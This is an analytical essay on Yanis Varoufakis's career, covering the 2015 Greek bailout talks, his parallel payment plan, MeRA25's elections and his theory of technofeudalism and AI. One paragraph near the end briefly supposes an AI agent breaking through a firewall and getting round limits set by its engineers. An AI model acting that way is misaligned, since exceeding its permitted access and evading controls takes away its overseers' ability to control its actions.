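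In late April Tsipras put Euclid Tsakalotos, another Syriza economist, in charge of coordinating the talks. On 25 June the creditors presented their terms, and on 27 June Tsipras called a referendum on them. The ECB then refused to raise the limit on emergency loans. The government closed the banks from 29 June and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June the loan agreement expired and Greece missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, 61.3% of voters said No to the terms, on a turnout of 62.5%.

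Varoufakis resigned the next day. At the time he said that some of Greece's partners in the Eurogroup wanted him absent, and that Tsipras thought this might help reach a deal. He now says more bluntly that his leaders capitulated and he resigned. On 13 July Tsipras accepted a third bailout, of up to €86 billion, on harsher terms than those the voters had rejected. Varoufakis voted against it in parliament and did not stand in the September election, which Tsipras won.

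Varoufakis claims that Tsipras called the referendum in order to lose it. On this theory, a No vote of 40 or 45% would have exceeded Syriza's 36% election result and looked like a personal success, while a Yes majority would have given him permission to surrender. On the night of the referendum, Varoufakis found him with black circles under his eyes, in an office that felt "like a wake". But Tsipras had campaigned for No and told voters that it would strengthen his hand. He may have believed this and then found that it wasn't true with the banks closed.

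### The parallel payment system

Varoufakis had planned a parallel payments system in case the banks closed. *2nd anniversary of the OXI vote & our parallel payments system* (Varoufakis, 2017) reprints the plan from his memoir. The tax office would open an account for every taxpayer and issue a PIN for transferring credits to other taxpayers or to the state.

Suppose the state owes €1 million to Company A but has no cash. Company A owes €30,000 to Jill, an employee, and €500,000 to its supplier, Company B. Jill owes €10,000 in tax and Company B owes €200,000. The tax office credits Company A's account with €1 million, Company A pays Jill and Company B from it, and they pay their taxes. This clears €530,000 of private debts and €210,000 of tax arrears without a bank.

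It also leaves €790,000 of credits in people's accounts. Nobody can withdraw them as cash, and they have value only because the state will accept them for later taxes, so the system was partly a way for the state to borrow, like the digital coins Varoufakis had proposed in Seattle. He also planned to sell credits online, with a published cap on the total.

He presented the system to the cabinet in March 2015, along with a bill to give debit cards to 300,000 poor families. He said the cards could later serve as identity cards that people could use to pay in shops, even with the banks closed. By his account, ministers embraced him afterwards, then kept quiet when the press mocked him for having had no plan B.

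The plan became public through a conference call between Varoufakis and investors on 16 July 2015. According to Central Banking's *Varoufakis reveals covert plan for parallel Greek currency*, he told them that a small team had designed it in the utmost secrecy. The team had considered secretly copying taxpayers' file numbers from the ministry's computers. In *Something is rotten in the eurozone kingdom*, Varoufakis (2015) calls this an "unorthodox" means of access and blames the troika, which he says denied Greek ministers access to key departments of their own ministries. When opponents accused him of treason, he answered that Tsipras had known everything.

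Varoufakis insists that his payment system was only a way of paying in euros, not a currency. He had rejected a real parallel currency, which Thomas Mayer, a former chief economist of Deutsche Bank, had suggested to him as a way of making Greek labour cheaper. But if shops had accepted the system's credits only at a discount, which seems likely in a panic, Greece would have had a second currency in practice. He told the cabinet that the system could switch to a new currency "at the press of a button", and in 2025 he described the second half of his plan as a way to "issue our own currency". He had certainly prepared for an exit from the euro, though his critics were wrong to infer that he wanted one. In *Fiscal money can make or break the Euro*, Varoufakis (2019) complained that Italy's government, which was then planning something similar, meant to use his idea to break up the eurozone.

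Varoufakis says Greece never used the system because Tsipras chose to surrender on the night of the referendum. But in August 2015 he also wrote that his team had not had time to properly consider the second phase, which included the identity cards and smartphone apps. In July he could have offered only a way to cancel debts and arrears, which would have been of little use for everyday purchases such as groceries.

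He had also rejected advice from some economist friends to limit withdrawals when he took office. He thought limits would look like preparation for leaving the euro, violate the spirit of a monetary union, and gain no time, because Greece's repayments between April and August set the deadline. He was right about the deadline, but limits would have left the banks with more cash in June.

### Was he playing a game?

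On 16 February 2015 Varoufakis denied in the New York Times that he was "busily devising bluffs, stratagems and outside options". He wrote that game theory takes the players' motives for granted, and that he would refuse bad terms because it was right to do so, whatever the consequences.

Many commentators thought the denial was itself a bargaining move. The day after it appeared, Gligorov (2015) guessed in *Greek negotiations* that Greece would do best if it stood firm and the eurozone gave way, and worst if neither side gave way. This is essentially the Hawk–Dove game that Varoufakis had tested on students in Sydney. A player wins that game by convincing the other that he cannot back down.

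In Good Authority, the political scientist Henry Farrell drew on Thomas Schelling's argument that it can be rational to appear irrational. A threat to accept disaster works better if it comes from someone who seems to act on principle. Farrell was sure that Varoufakis was sincere about Europe's debt policy, but pointed out that a cunning bargainer would have written the same article. In openDemocracy's *What's in a game?*, the game theorist David Harbord similarly read the article as a public pledge that made it harder for Varoufakis to make concessions.

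James Galbraith, Varoufakis's colleague from Texas, denied that game theory applied to the talks, arguing that players in a game know each other's motives and payoffs. Harbord replied that Harsanyi had analysed games in which players lack this knowledge, and added that Galbraith's own account of the talks closely resembled Schelling's work. Galbraith had compared the coalition with the Independent Greeks to burning one's boats, a sign that Greece had "no Plan B".

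Greece did have one, and Galbraith himself worked on contingency plans that spring. Varoufakis's later accounts are hard to reconcile with the denial, because the payment system was an outside option and the threat over the ECB's bonds was a stratagem. He can still say that he was not bluffing, because he meant to carry out the threat. But he couldn't do so without Tsipras, and if the message to Draghi's staff was real, the ECB knew that too.

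### What the standoff cost

Klaus Regling, the head of the eurozone's rescue fund, put the cost to Greece at about €100 billion. According to Greek Reporter, he started from the IMF's December 2014 forecasts of 2.5% growth in 2015 and 3.5% in 2016. Greece had a recession instead, so he counted 6% of national income as lost. But Greece's national income was around €180 billion, so a 6% loss would be about €11 billion a year and would take nine years to reach €100 billion. According to To Vima, Regling admitted that there was no scientific way to calculate the cost and mentioned a Bank of Greece estimate of about €80 billion.

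Thomas Wieser, who had chaired the officials preparing the Eurogroup's meetings, doubled Regling's figure to €200 billion, though he blamed the whole Greek government and not only Varoufakis. Naftemporiki's *Wieser stands by 200bln€ damages estimate from Greece's 2015 negotiations* (2018) reports his argument that an economy that shrinks by 20% in one year and recovers the next has lost 20% of a year's income. The income and jobs lost in later years, he argued, could bring the total to a full year's income. But Greek output fell by far less than 20% in 2015. The Corner's *Check, Please* found that even after the bank closures it was only 2.4% lower than a year before, partly because people had already hoarded cash. It put the cost to the economy at about €10 billion and counted the damage to the banks separately.

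Varoufakis thanked the troika for its "touching" efforts to vindicate him with such nonsense. His defenders, whom his movement DiEM25 quotes in *Economists' opinions now*, dispute who caused the damage. Galbraith and Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, say the creditors strangled the economy by depriving its banks of cash. Hans-Werner Sinn, a conservative German economist, thinks Varoufakis saved Greece billions, because the creditors would not have agreed to a third bailout without the threat of a payment system that could become a new currency. Sinn's argument is awkward for Varoufakis, who opposed the third bailout and denied that he was planning a currency.

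The estimates of €100 billion and more are poorly supported. Still, a government that chooses a confrontation is responsible for some of its foreseeable costs, and Varoufakis had warned Tsipras that the creditors would threaten to close the banks.

### DiEM25 and MeRA25

Varoufakis concluded that no single government could change the eurozone from inside the Eurogroup. In *And the Weak Suffer What They Must?* (2016), he traced the eurozone's faults to the collapse of the dollar-based system of fixed exchange rates in 1971. European governments tried to rebuild fixed rates among themselves, but without a mechanism for moving surpluses, a flaw he had described in *The Global Minotaur*. The title comes from Thucydides, who has the Athenians say it to the people of Melos, a small island they then destroy.

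On 9 February 2016 Varoufakis launched the Democracy in Europe Movement 2025, or DiEM25, at a theatre in Berlin. According to its manifesto, the European Union would either become democratic or disintegrate. The founders wanted live broadcasts of meetings like the Eurogroup's immediately, and an economic programme much like his *Modest Proposal* within a year. An elected assembly would then write a democratic constitution to replace the treaties by 2025, but no assembly had been formed by the end of that year. In 2020 the movement published recordings he had made of Eurogroup meetings.

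In 2016 he campaigned for Britain to stay in the EU, and in 2018 he and the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a worldwide alliance of the left. The alliance became the Progressive International, which began work in May 2020.

DiEM25 also entered elections. In March 2018 Varoufakis founded a Greek party, MeRA25, whose initials spell the Greek word for "day", like the Latin *diem*. He stood for the European Parliament in Germany in 2019, but his list won no seats. In Greece a party needs 3% of the vote to win seats, and MeRA25's share has stayed close to 3%.

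| Election | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, May 2019 | 162,328 | just under 3% | 0 of 21 |
| Greek parliament, July 2019 | 194,232 | 3.44% | 9 of 300 |
| Greek parliament, May 2023 | 155,085 | 2.63% | 0 of 300 |
| Greek parliament, June 2023 | 130,276 | 2.50% | 0 of 300 |
| European Parliament, June 2024 | 101,127 | 2.54% | 0 of 21 |

In May 2019 the party missed the threshold by 49 votes. It cleared the threshold six weeks later, and Varoufakis sat in parliament until May 2023, when the party lost all its seats despite an alliance with another left-wing party, Popular Unity. He blamed Syriza's leaders for the conservative victory. The party's programme still includes the payment system, as a plan for free public digital payments called Dimitra.

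In June 2023 the party fell only about 26,000 votes short of the 3% threshold, so even a small ally could help it get into parliament. Varoufakis relaunched it as "MeRA25 Unifying Left" in April 2026, and in June he made an offer to the rest of the radical left. *Βαρουφάκης* (Καλαντζή, 2026) reports that members of other organisations, even ones that dislike MeRA25, could stand on its lists and leave it the day after their election. They only had to agree on taking back the public property that Greece had lost. The offer would give each small group a chance of seats it could not win alone, but voters could not be sure what else they were voting for. In the anti-capitalist newspaper Prin, Κρεασίδης (2026), in *Ατομικό προσκλητήριο Βαρουφάκη με συνταγή… Τσίπρα*, had already called the demand vague because Varoufakis did not make a break with the system a precondition.

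The offer did not extend to Tsipras, who had left Syriza and founded a new party. When a television interviewer asked Varoufakis in September 2026 whether he would join a coalition government that included Tsipras, he answered, "I prefer death," according to *Γιάνης Βαρουφάκης* (Κολυβά, 2026). He said that he had once supported Tsipras with his whole being, and that a soufflé does not rise twice.

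The third bailout also divides him from the New Left, which broke away from Syriza in 2023 and includes Tsakalotos, his successor as finance minister. In November Varoufakis said that MeRA25 could not work with people who still believed that the bailout had saved the country or that there had been no alternative. Sources in the New Left replied that judgements about the past should not cloud present aims (Κουνέλη, 2026, *Στον αέρα τα σενάρια συνεργασίας ΜέΡΑ25*). On 4 December a speaker from MeRA25 asked the New Left's congress whether it still considered the third bailout a legitimate choice for the radical left, and many delegates booed. Varoufakis wrote the next day that any cooperation depended on this question alone (Χριστόπουλος, 2026, *Συνέδριο Νέας Αριστεράς*).

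## How he came to write about digital platforms, 2020 to 2026

While he led MeRA25, Varoufakis went back to the digital economies he had studied at Valve, this time as an opponent of the companies that run them. Earlier, the technology that worried him had been robots. In *Talking to My Daughter About the Economy*, a short introduction published in Greek in 2013 and in English in 2017, he argues that a company saves money when it replaces workers with machines, but if every company does this, they all lose customers, because machines don't buy anything. In 2016 he lectured in New York on "The Death of Capitalism". According to The New Daily's *The future of work is … slavery* (2016), he predicted that "magnificent machines" would bring capitalism down and return people to a kind of feudal slavery.

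### Facebook's unpaid workers

In the novel *Another Now* (2020), he turned from factories to platforms. His characters discover a parallel world in which people got rid of capitalism after the crash of 2008. Godfrey (2021) quotes a passage in which one of them, Costa, complains that Facebook pays its employees 1% of its revenue and its users nothing, while Walmart pays out 40% in wages. Another character, Eva, decides that Facebook owes its returns to "a species of techno-feudalism" that makes billions of people work for free.

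Varoufakis has repeated the figure of 1% outside fiction. He told Morozov (2022), in *Discussing Crypto, the Left & Technofeudalism with Evgeny Morozov*, that Big Tech's workers do not collect even 1% of their employers' revenue. This figure is wrong. In 2019 Facebook had about 45,000 employees and revenue of about $71 billion, so 1% would have been less than $16,000 each, but half the employees earned more than $240,000. The users do work unpaid, but the employees' share of revenue was probably nearer 15%.

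The novel also describes an economy without capitalists. Each employee holds one share in the firm, and nobody can trade shares. The central bank gives everyone a digital account and pays a basic income into it. Businesses bid for leases in a perpetual auction, which pays for each county's social housing and other common property. In the story, rebels bring capitalism down partly through attacks on financial markets. When small investors drove up the price of GameStop shares in 2021 to hurt hedge funds, American journalists rang Varoufakis to ask whether his invented "Crowdshorters" were in action.

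### Money in place of profit

In *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over*, Varoufakis (2021) made a much larger claim, that capitalism itself was ending, "not with a revolutionary bang, but with an evolutionary whimper". His reasons were that platforms were replacing markets and that central bank money was replacing private profit as the economy's driving force.

Varoufakis's account of how technology companies were financed starts in 2008, when central banks began creating huge sums to rescue the banks. Governments were cutting spending and households were poor, so companies saw little reason to build factories. As the Russian Marxist Boris Kagarlitsky retells the argument in *Yanis Varoufakis's 'Technofeudalism'* (2026), much of the money went into technology companies instead. A social network needed less investment than a factory, and its users, who had little to spend, could join for free.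 Kagarlitsky accepts this part of the account.

Varoufakis likes to illustrate his argument with 12 August 2020, when Britain announced a disastrous fall in national income. He says investors in London were delighted because they expected the Bank of England to create more money for buying shares. But lower interest rates raise share prices even if investors care only about profit. A share that will pay £5 a year forever is worth £100 to someone who wants a 5% return, and £125 to someone who will accept 4%.

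He also told Morozov that the US Federal Reserve could not stop creating money without bringing "the house down". The Fed stopped that year, and by the summer of 2023 it had raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5%. Technology shares fell sharply and a few American banks failed, but the shares recovered and later reached new highs. Cheap money may well have helped to build the platforms, but they could survive without it.

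In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced a "metaverse", a virtual world where people would work, shop and meet. DiEM25 appealed for help against "private digital fiefdoms" full of "neo-serfs". Varoufakis saw the plan as a larger version of Steam. Valve's players had come for the games and stayed to trade and make friends, and he thought Mark Zuckerberg wanted to put billions of people who did not play games into a similar economy, with himself as "techno-lord". Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, but few people used it.

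### Ten dollars for an app

Varoufakis set out the full version of the theory in *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism* (2023). According to Socialist Standard's *Technofeudalism?* (2024), he wrote the book as an imagined conversation with his late father, who had asked whether networked computers would make capitalism impossible to overthrow or expose its fatal weakness.

The main new idea is cloud capital, which he had called "command capital" in the 2022 interview. People have always made capital goods, from fishing rods to industrial robots, to produce something else. Cloud capital consists of networked machines and algorithms, such as those behind Amazon and Facebook, and he says its purpose is to change people's behaviour. It steers what they buy and gets them to improve it without pay, since every review, post and journey with Google Maps switched on makes the system more useful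 to its owner.

The owner can then charge other businesses for access to the users, a charge Varoufakis calls cloud rent. If an app sells for $10 in a store that takes 30%, the store's owner keeps $3 and the developer gets $7. If the developer's costs average $5 per copy sold, the fee cuts the profit from $5 to $2. The developer cannot recover the fee by raising the price, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, and so the price that brings in the most revenue also maximises the developer's 70% share.

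Varoufakis told Aftermath that such fees are simply rent because each extra sale costs the store next to nothing. That test is too broad, because an extra copy also costs the developer next to nothing, which would make nearly all of the developer's $7 rent too. Apple had to develop a phone and a store before it could charge anyone, just as the developer had to write the app. A better question is whether 30% is far more than Apple needs to recover those costs, and he may be right that it is.

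Varoufakis estimates that Amazon takes up to 40% of the price, and its sellers have to pay for each item they make. A manufacturer who spends $100 on an espresso machine and keeps 60% of the price must charge $167 just to cover that cost. Buyers therefore pay some of the rent. Some of the fee isn't rent, since Amazon stores and delivers the goods for many sellers.

Varoufakis argues that Amazon is not a market. Two friends in a shopping mall see the same goods and can talk each other out of buying them, but two people who type the same words into Amazon may get different results and cannot talk to each other there. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) compares Amazon to Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, which matched supply with demand before setting prices.

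Varoufakis (2023) recalls hearing Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of planning, describe leaving a shop with something he hadn't known he wanted. Hayek's point was that no official could know what people want if they don't know it themselves. Varoufakis thinks Amazon can know this, because its algorithm learns from years of searches and purchases and can create a desire before satisfying it.

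This is a good answer to Hayek, but Gosplan is a poor comparison. Independent sellers on Amazon set their own prices and can undercut each other, and customers can check another shop in seconds. The algorithm can steer customers towards a more expensive espresso machine, but that is different from setting its price. In 2023 US regulators sued Amazon, accusing it of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. That supports Varoufakis's view of Amazon's power, though the regulators brought the case under ordinary monopoly law.

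### Still capitalism?

In the 2022 interview, Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, raised the main objection to Varoufakis's view. He asked why Amazon and Google should not be called capitalists. Landlords can sit back and collect rent, he argued, but these companies invest enormous sums and compete with each other in advertising and cloud computing.

Varoufakis agreed that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk "are nothing like the lazy aristocrats" of feudal times, but replied that the important question is what their investment produces. A car company invests in machines that make cars, he argued, while Bezos invests in the power to direct buyers and sellers, and can take part of the profit on goods made in other people's factories.

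This deals with the investment but not with the competition. If Google and Amazon compete for the same advertiser, either can lose, so each chases profit much as any other company does. Varoufakis's distinction between old giants that made things and new ones that don't is also too sharp, since his list of new lords includes Apple and Tesla. Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, accepts much of his diagnosis but rejects the word "technofeudalism", because there are data centres and profits behind the cloud.

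In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov credited the left-wing writers who used feudal language, including Varoufakis, with not claiming that capitalism was completely extinct. Varoufakis then made that claim in the subtitle of his book. Jodi Dean, whom Morozov had also criticized, complained in New Left Review's *Same As It Ever Was?* that Morozov dismissed comparisons with feudalism as attention-seeking.

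Kagarlitsky objects on historical grounds. He read the book in a Russian penal colony, where he is serving five years for opposing the war on Ukraine, and agreed with almost every sentence until he reached the argument about feudalism. Varoufakis treats feudalism as an economy of rent. Kagarlitsky replies that medieval lords took labour and crops directly from peasants, and that rent spread once capitalism was already undermining the lords. Lords also did not own their land in the modern sense, because the king, the lord and the village all had rights over the same fields, whereas Amazon owns its servers outright, as a capitalist would.

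Varoufakis had already partly conceded this. In the interview where he said that rents drove feudalism, he also said that feudalism rested on taking goods directly from peasants. He still thinks the name matters. California DSA's *Book Review* quotes his comparison with the word "fascist", which he thinks people should keep for regimes that really are fascist. He also points out that in the 1780s feudal lords looked stronger than ever while capitalism was already displacing them. This example shows how such a change could go unnoticed, but it would fit any prediction of capitalism's end equally well.

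The writer Cory Doctorow thought Varoufakis made "an excellent case" that capitalism had died a decade earlier (*Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig*, 2023). Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, listed talk of technofeudalism among the "stupid things" people say about AI, though like Varoufakis, he accuses the largest AI companies of extracting data and attention from everyone else. Monopoly seems to explain most of Varoufakis's evidence without supposing a new economic system.

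### Valve's share of the blame, and the remedies

Varoufakis now counts Valve among the creators of technofeudalism, though he says it never meant to be one. He told Aftermath that the people he met there "just loved to play games". But he says Valve became "part of the problem" when it took control of the trade in scarce items to keep that trade from going elsewhere. He compares its staff to people who took part in early capitalism and would have been horrified by a description of Goldman Sachs.

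This is rather lenient towards Valve and its former adviser on monetisation. Valve charges about 15% on sales of Team Fortress 2 items in its marketplace, but a company that only wanted to keep trade safe could have hosted it at cost.

Varoufakis wants a "cloud tax" on the big internet companies. He would also make companies put 30% of their shares into a public fund, which would pay out the dividends to everyone as a basic income. If the companies were worth $20 trillion and paid dividends of 1% a year, the fund would receive $60 billion, or about $176 for each of 340 million Americans. Even if the companies earned 4% of their value and paid out all of it, each person would get about $706 a year, which is too little to live on.

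In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) suggests starting with smaller steps such as interoperability, which would let people leave a platform and still reach their friends on it, as they can when they change telephone companies. This looks more promising, because platforms can extract less rent from users who can leave easily. But it would also make platforms compete, which fits poorly with his claim that markets are already dead.

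### AI as cloud capital

Varoufakis mostly treats artificial intelligence as a stronger form of cloud capital. In an essay on Homer and technology, Varoufakis (2026) groups the large language models behind chatbots with the algorithms behind Amazon's assistant Alexa. Billions of people helped make them by writing, tagging pictures and correcting a chatbot's mistakes, and a few firms own them.

He makes an exception for AI subscriptions, which he regards as ordinary capitalist goods, like newspaper subscriptions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that he considers as good as ChatGPT and far cheaper to produce. He concluded that companies could not make lasting profits from subscriptions, and in February 2026 he predicted that any company relying on them would have to switch to charging cloud rent or fail. He underrates what people will pay for a better model,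 and companies kept selling subscriptions long after DeepSeek's release.

He worries more about an assistant that remembers everything its user has told it and talks like a friend. He thinks leaving it for a competitor would feel like a divorce, and its owner could steer the user's purchases for years. He points to Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, as an early sign, accusing it of using AI to charge each customer as much as that customer will pay.

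Suppose three people would pay at most $10, $8 and $6 for groceries that cost the shop $5. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $8. It sells to two of them and makes $6, and the customer who would have paid $10 saves $2. If it knows each person's limit and charges them that, it makes $9 and nobody saves anything, although the third person now gets groceries too. Instacart did not charge each customer their limit, but consumer groups found in 2025 that it was showing people different prices for the same goods. The company denied using personal data and ended the price tests that December, two months before Varoufakis's article.

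Varoufakis expects all this to end in collapse. As platforms take more rent and pay out less in wages, people have less to spend. Other companies' profits then fall, and eventually so do the rents, much as predators starve after eating too many of their prey. This is the old argument about robots, with rent added. But rent reduces total spending only if the platforms' owners hoard it, and in *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity*, Varufakis (2026) himself expects them to invest it in more AI. That spending pays builders, engineers and chipmakers.

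The article, which had appeared in German in October 2026 as *Die Illusion der KI-Produktivität* (Varoufakis, 2026), is about what economists mean by productivity. Varoufakis has no doubt that AI will greatly increase the number of tasks done per hour of human work, but he expects the money value produced per hour to fall, at least in the West, where companies use AI mainly in services. For example, a translator who used to do ten pages a day at $30 a page and now does 200 at $1 would translate twenty times as much but earn $200 a day instead of $300.

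Economists would normally correct for the fall in price and record a huge rise in productivity, with most of the benefit going to her customers. Varoufakis's gloomier conclusion holds only if the owners of AI take that benefit as rent. They can do so only if customers have no cheaper alternative, and his own example of DeepSeek suggests that customers often will have one. He adds that once profits and wages have collapsed, neither a basic income of any politically feasible size nor a wealth tax will save the system. By that reasoning, his own fund is also unlikely to save it unless governments set it up early.

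In *The transhumanist future is closer than you think*, Varoufakis and Munchau (2026) treated AI's success with hard mathematical problems as a sign of a large threat to the labour market. A month later, in *AI and the false consciousness trap*, Varoufakis (2026) called chatbots "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. That description is hard to reconcile with AI's success in mathematics.

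That article was a reply to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and declared it conscious. Varoufakis argues that people who believe this will welcome a chatbot's influence and so hand more power to its owners. He also argues that if chatbots really were conscious, owning them would be slavery. Both points may be true, but neither helps to decide whether chatbots are conscious. He argues more directly that they aren't, because only physical causes are at work in them, but the same is true of brains.

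He looks for human decisions behind AI's dangers as well. *Ya yapay zeka kontrolden çıkarsa?* (Avjîn, 2026) reports on a September 2026 broadcast in which he discussed AI agents, programs that carry out commands instead of only suggesting them. If an agent breaks through a firewall, he wants to know why engineers let it run such commands without a person's approval. This is a fair question for a company, but it is less of an answer to people who fear that a capable agent will find a way round the limits its engineers set.

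Since April 2025 he has also written about the ideology of the owners, which he calls "techlordism". In *Palantir and the New Order*, Varoufakis (2026), he argues that techlordism justifies replacing people with cloud capital everywhere, from medicine to raising children, just as neoliberalism justified freeing finance from regulation. Much of the article is a scathing paraphrase of a post by Palantir, which sells software to armies and governments, so it is a less reliable source for the company's views than for his opinion of it.

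His latest book, *Raise Your Soul! A personal history of resistance* (2025), is a family memoir that tells the story of modern Greece through the lives of women who influenced him, and it has little to do with platforms. UnHerd published another autobiographical piece, *In defence of the leather jacket*, Varoufakis (2026), on 5 December 2026. In it he complains that Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have spoiled a garment that used to show its wearer had no boss. He had worn his as a motorcyclist and as an academic, a job in which he accepted modest pay for the freedom of having no real boss and nothing to sell. Huang made his fortune by selling chips at a profit, and Varoufakis writes that these chips power the machines behind "our new technofeudal order".
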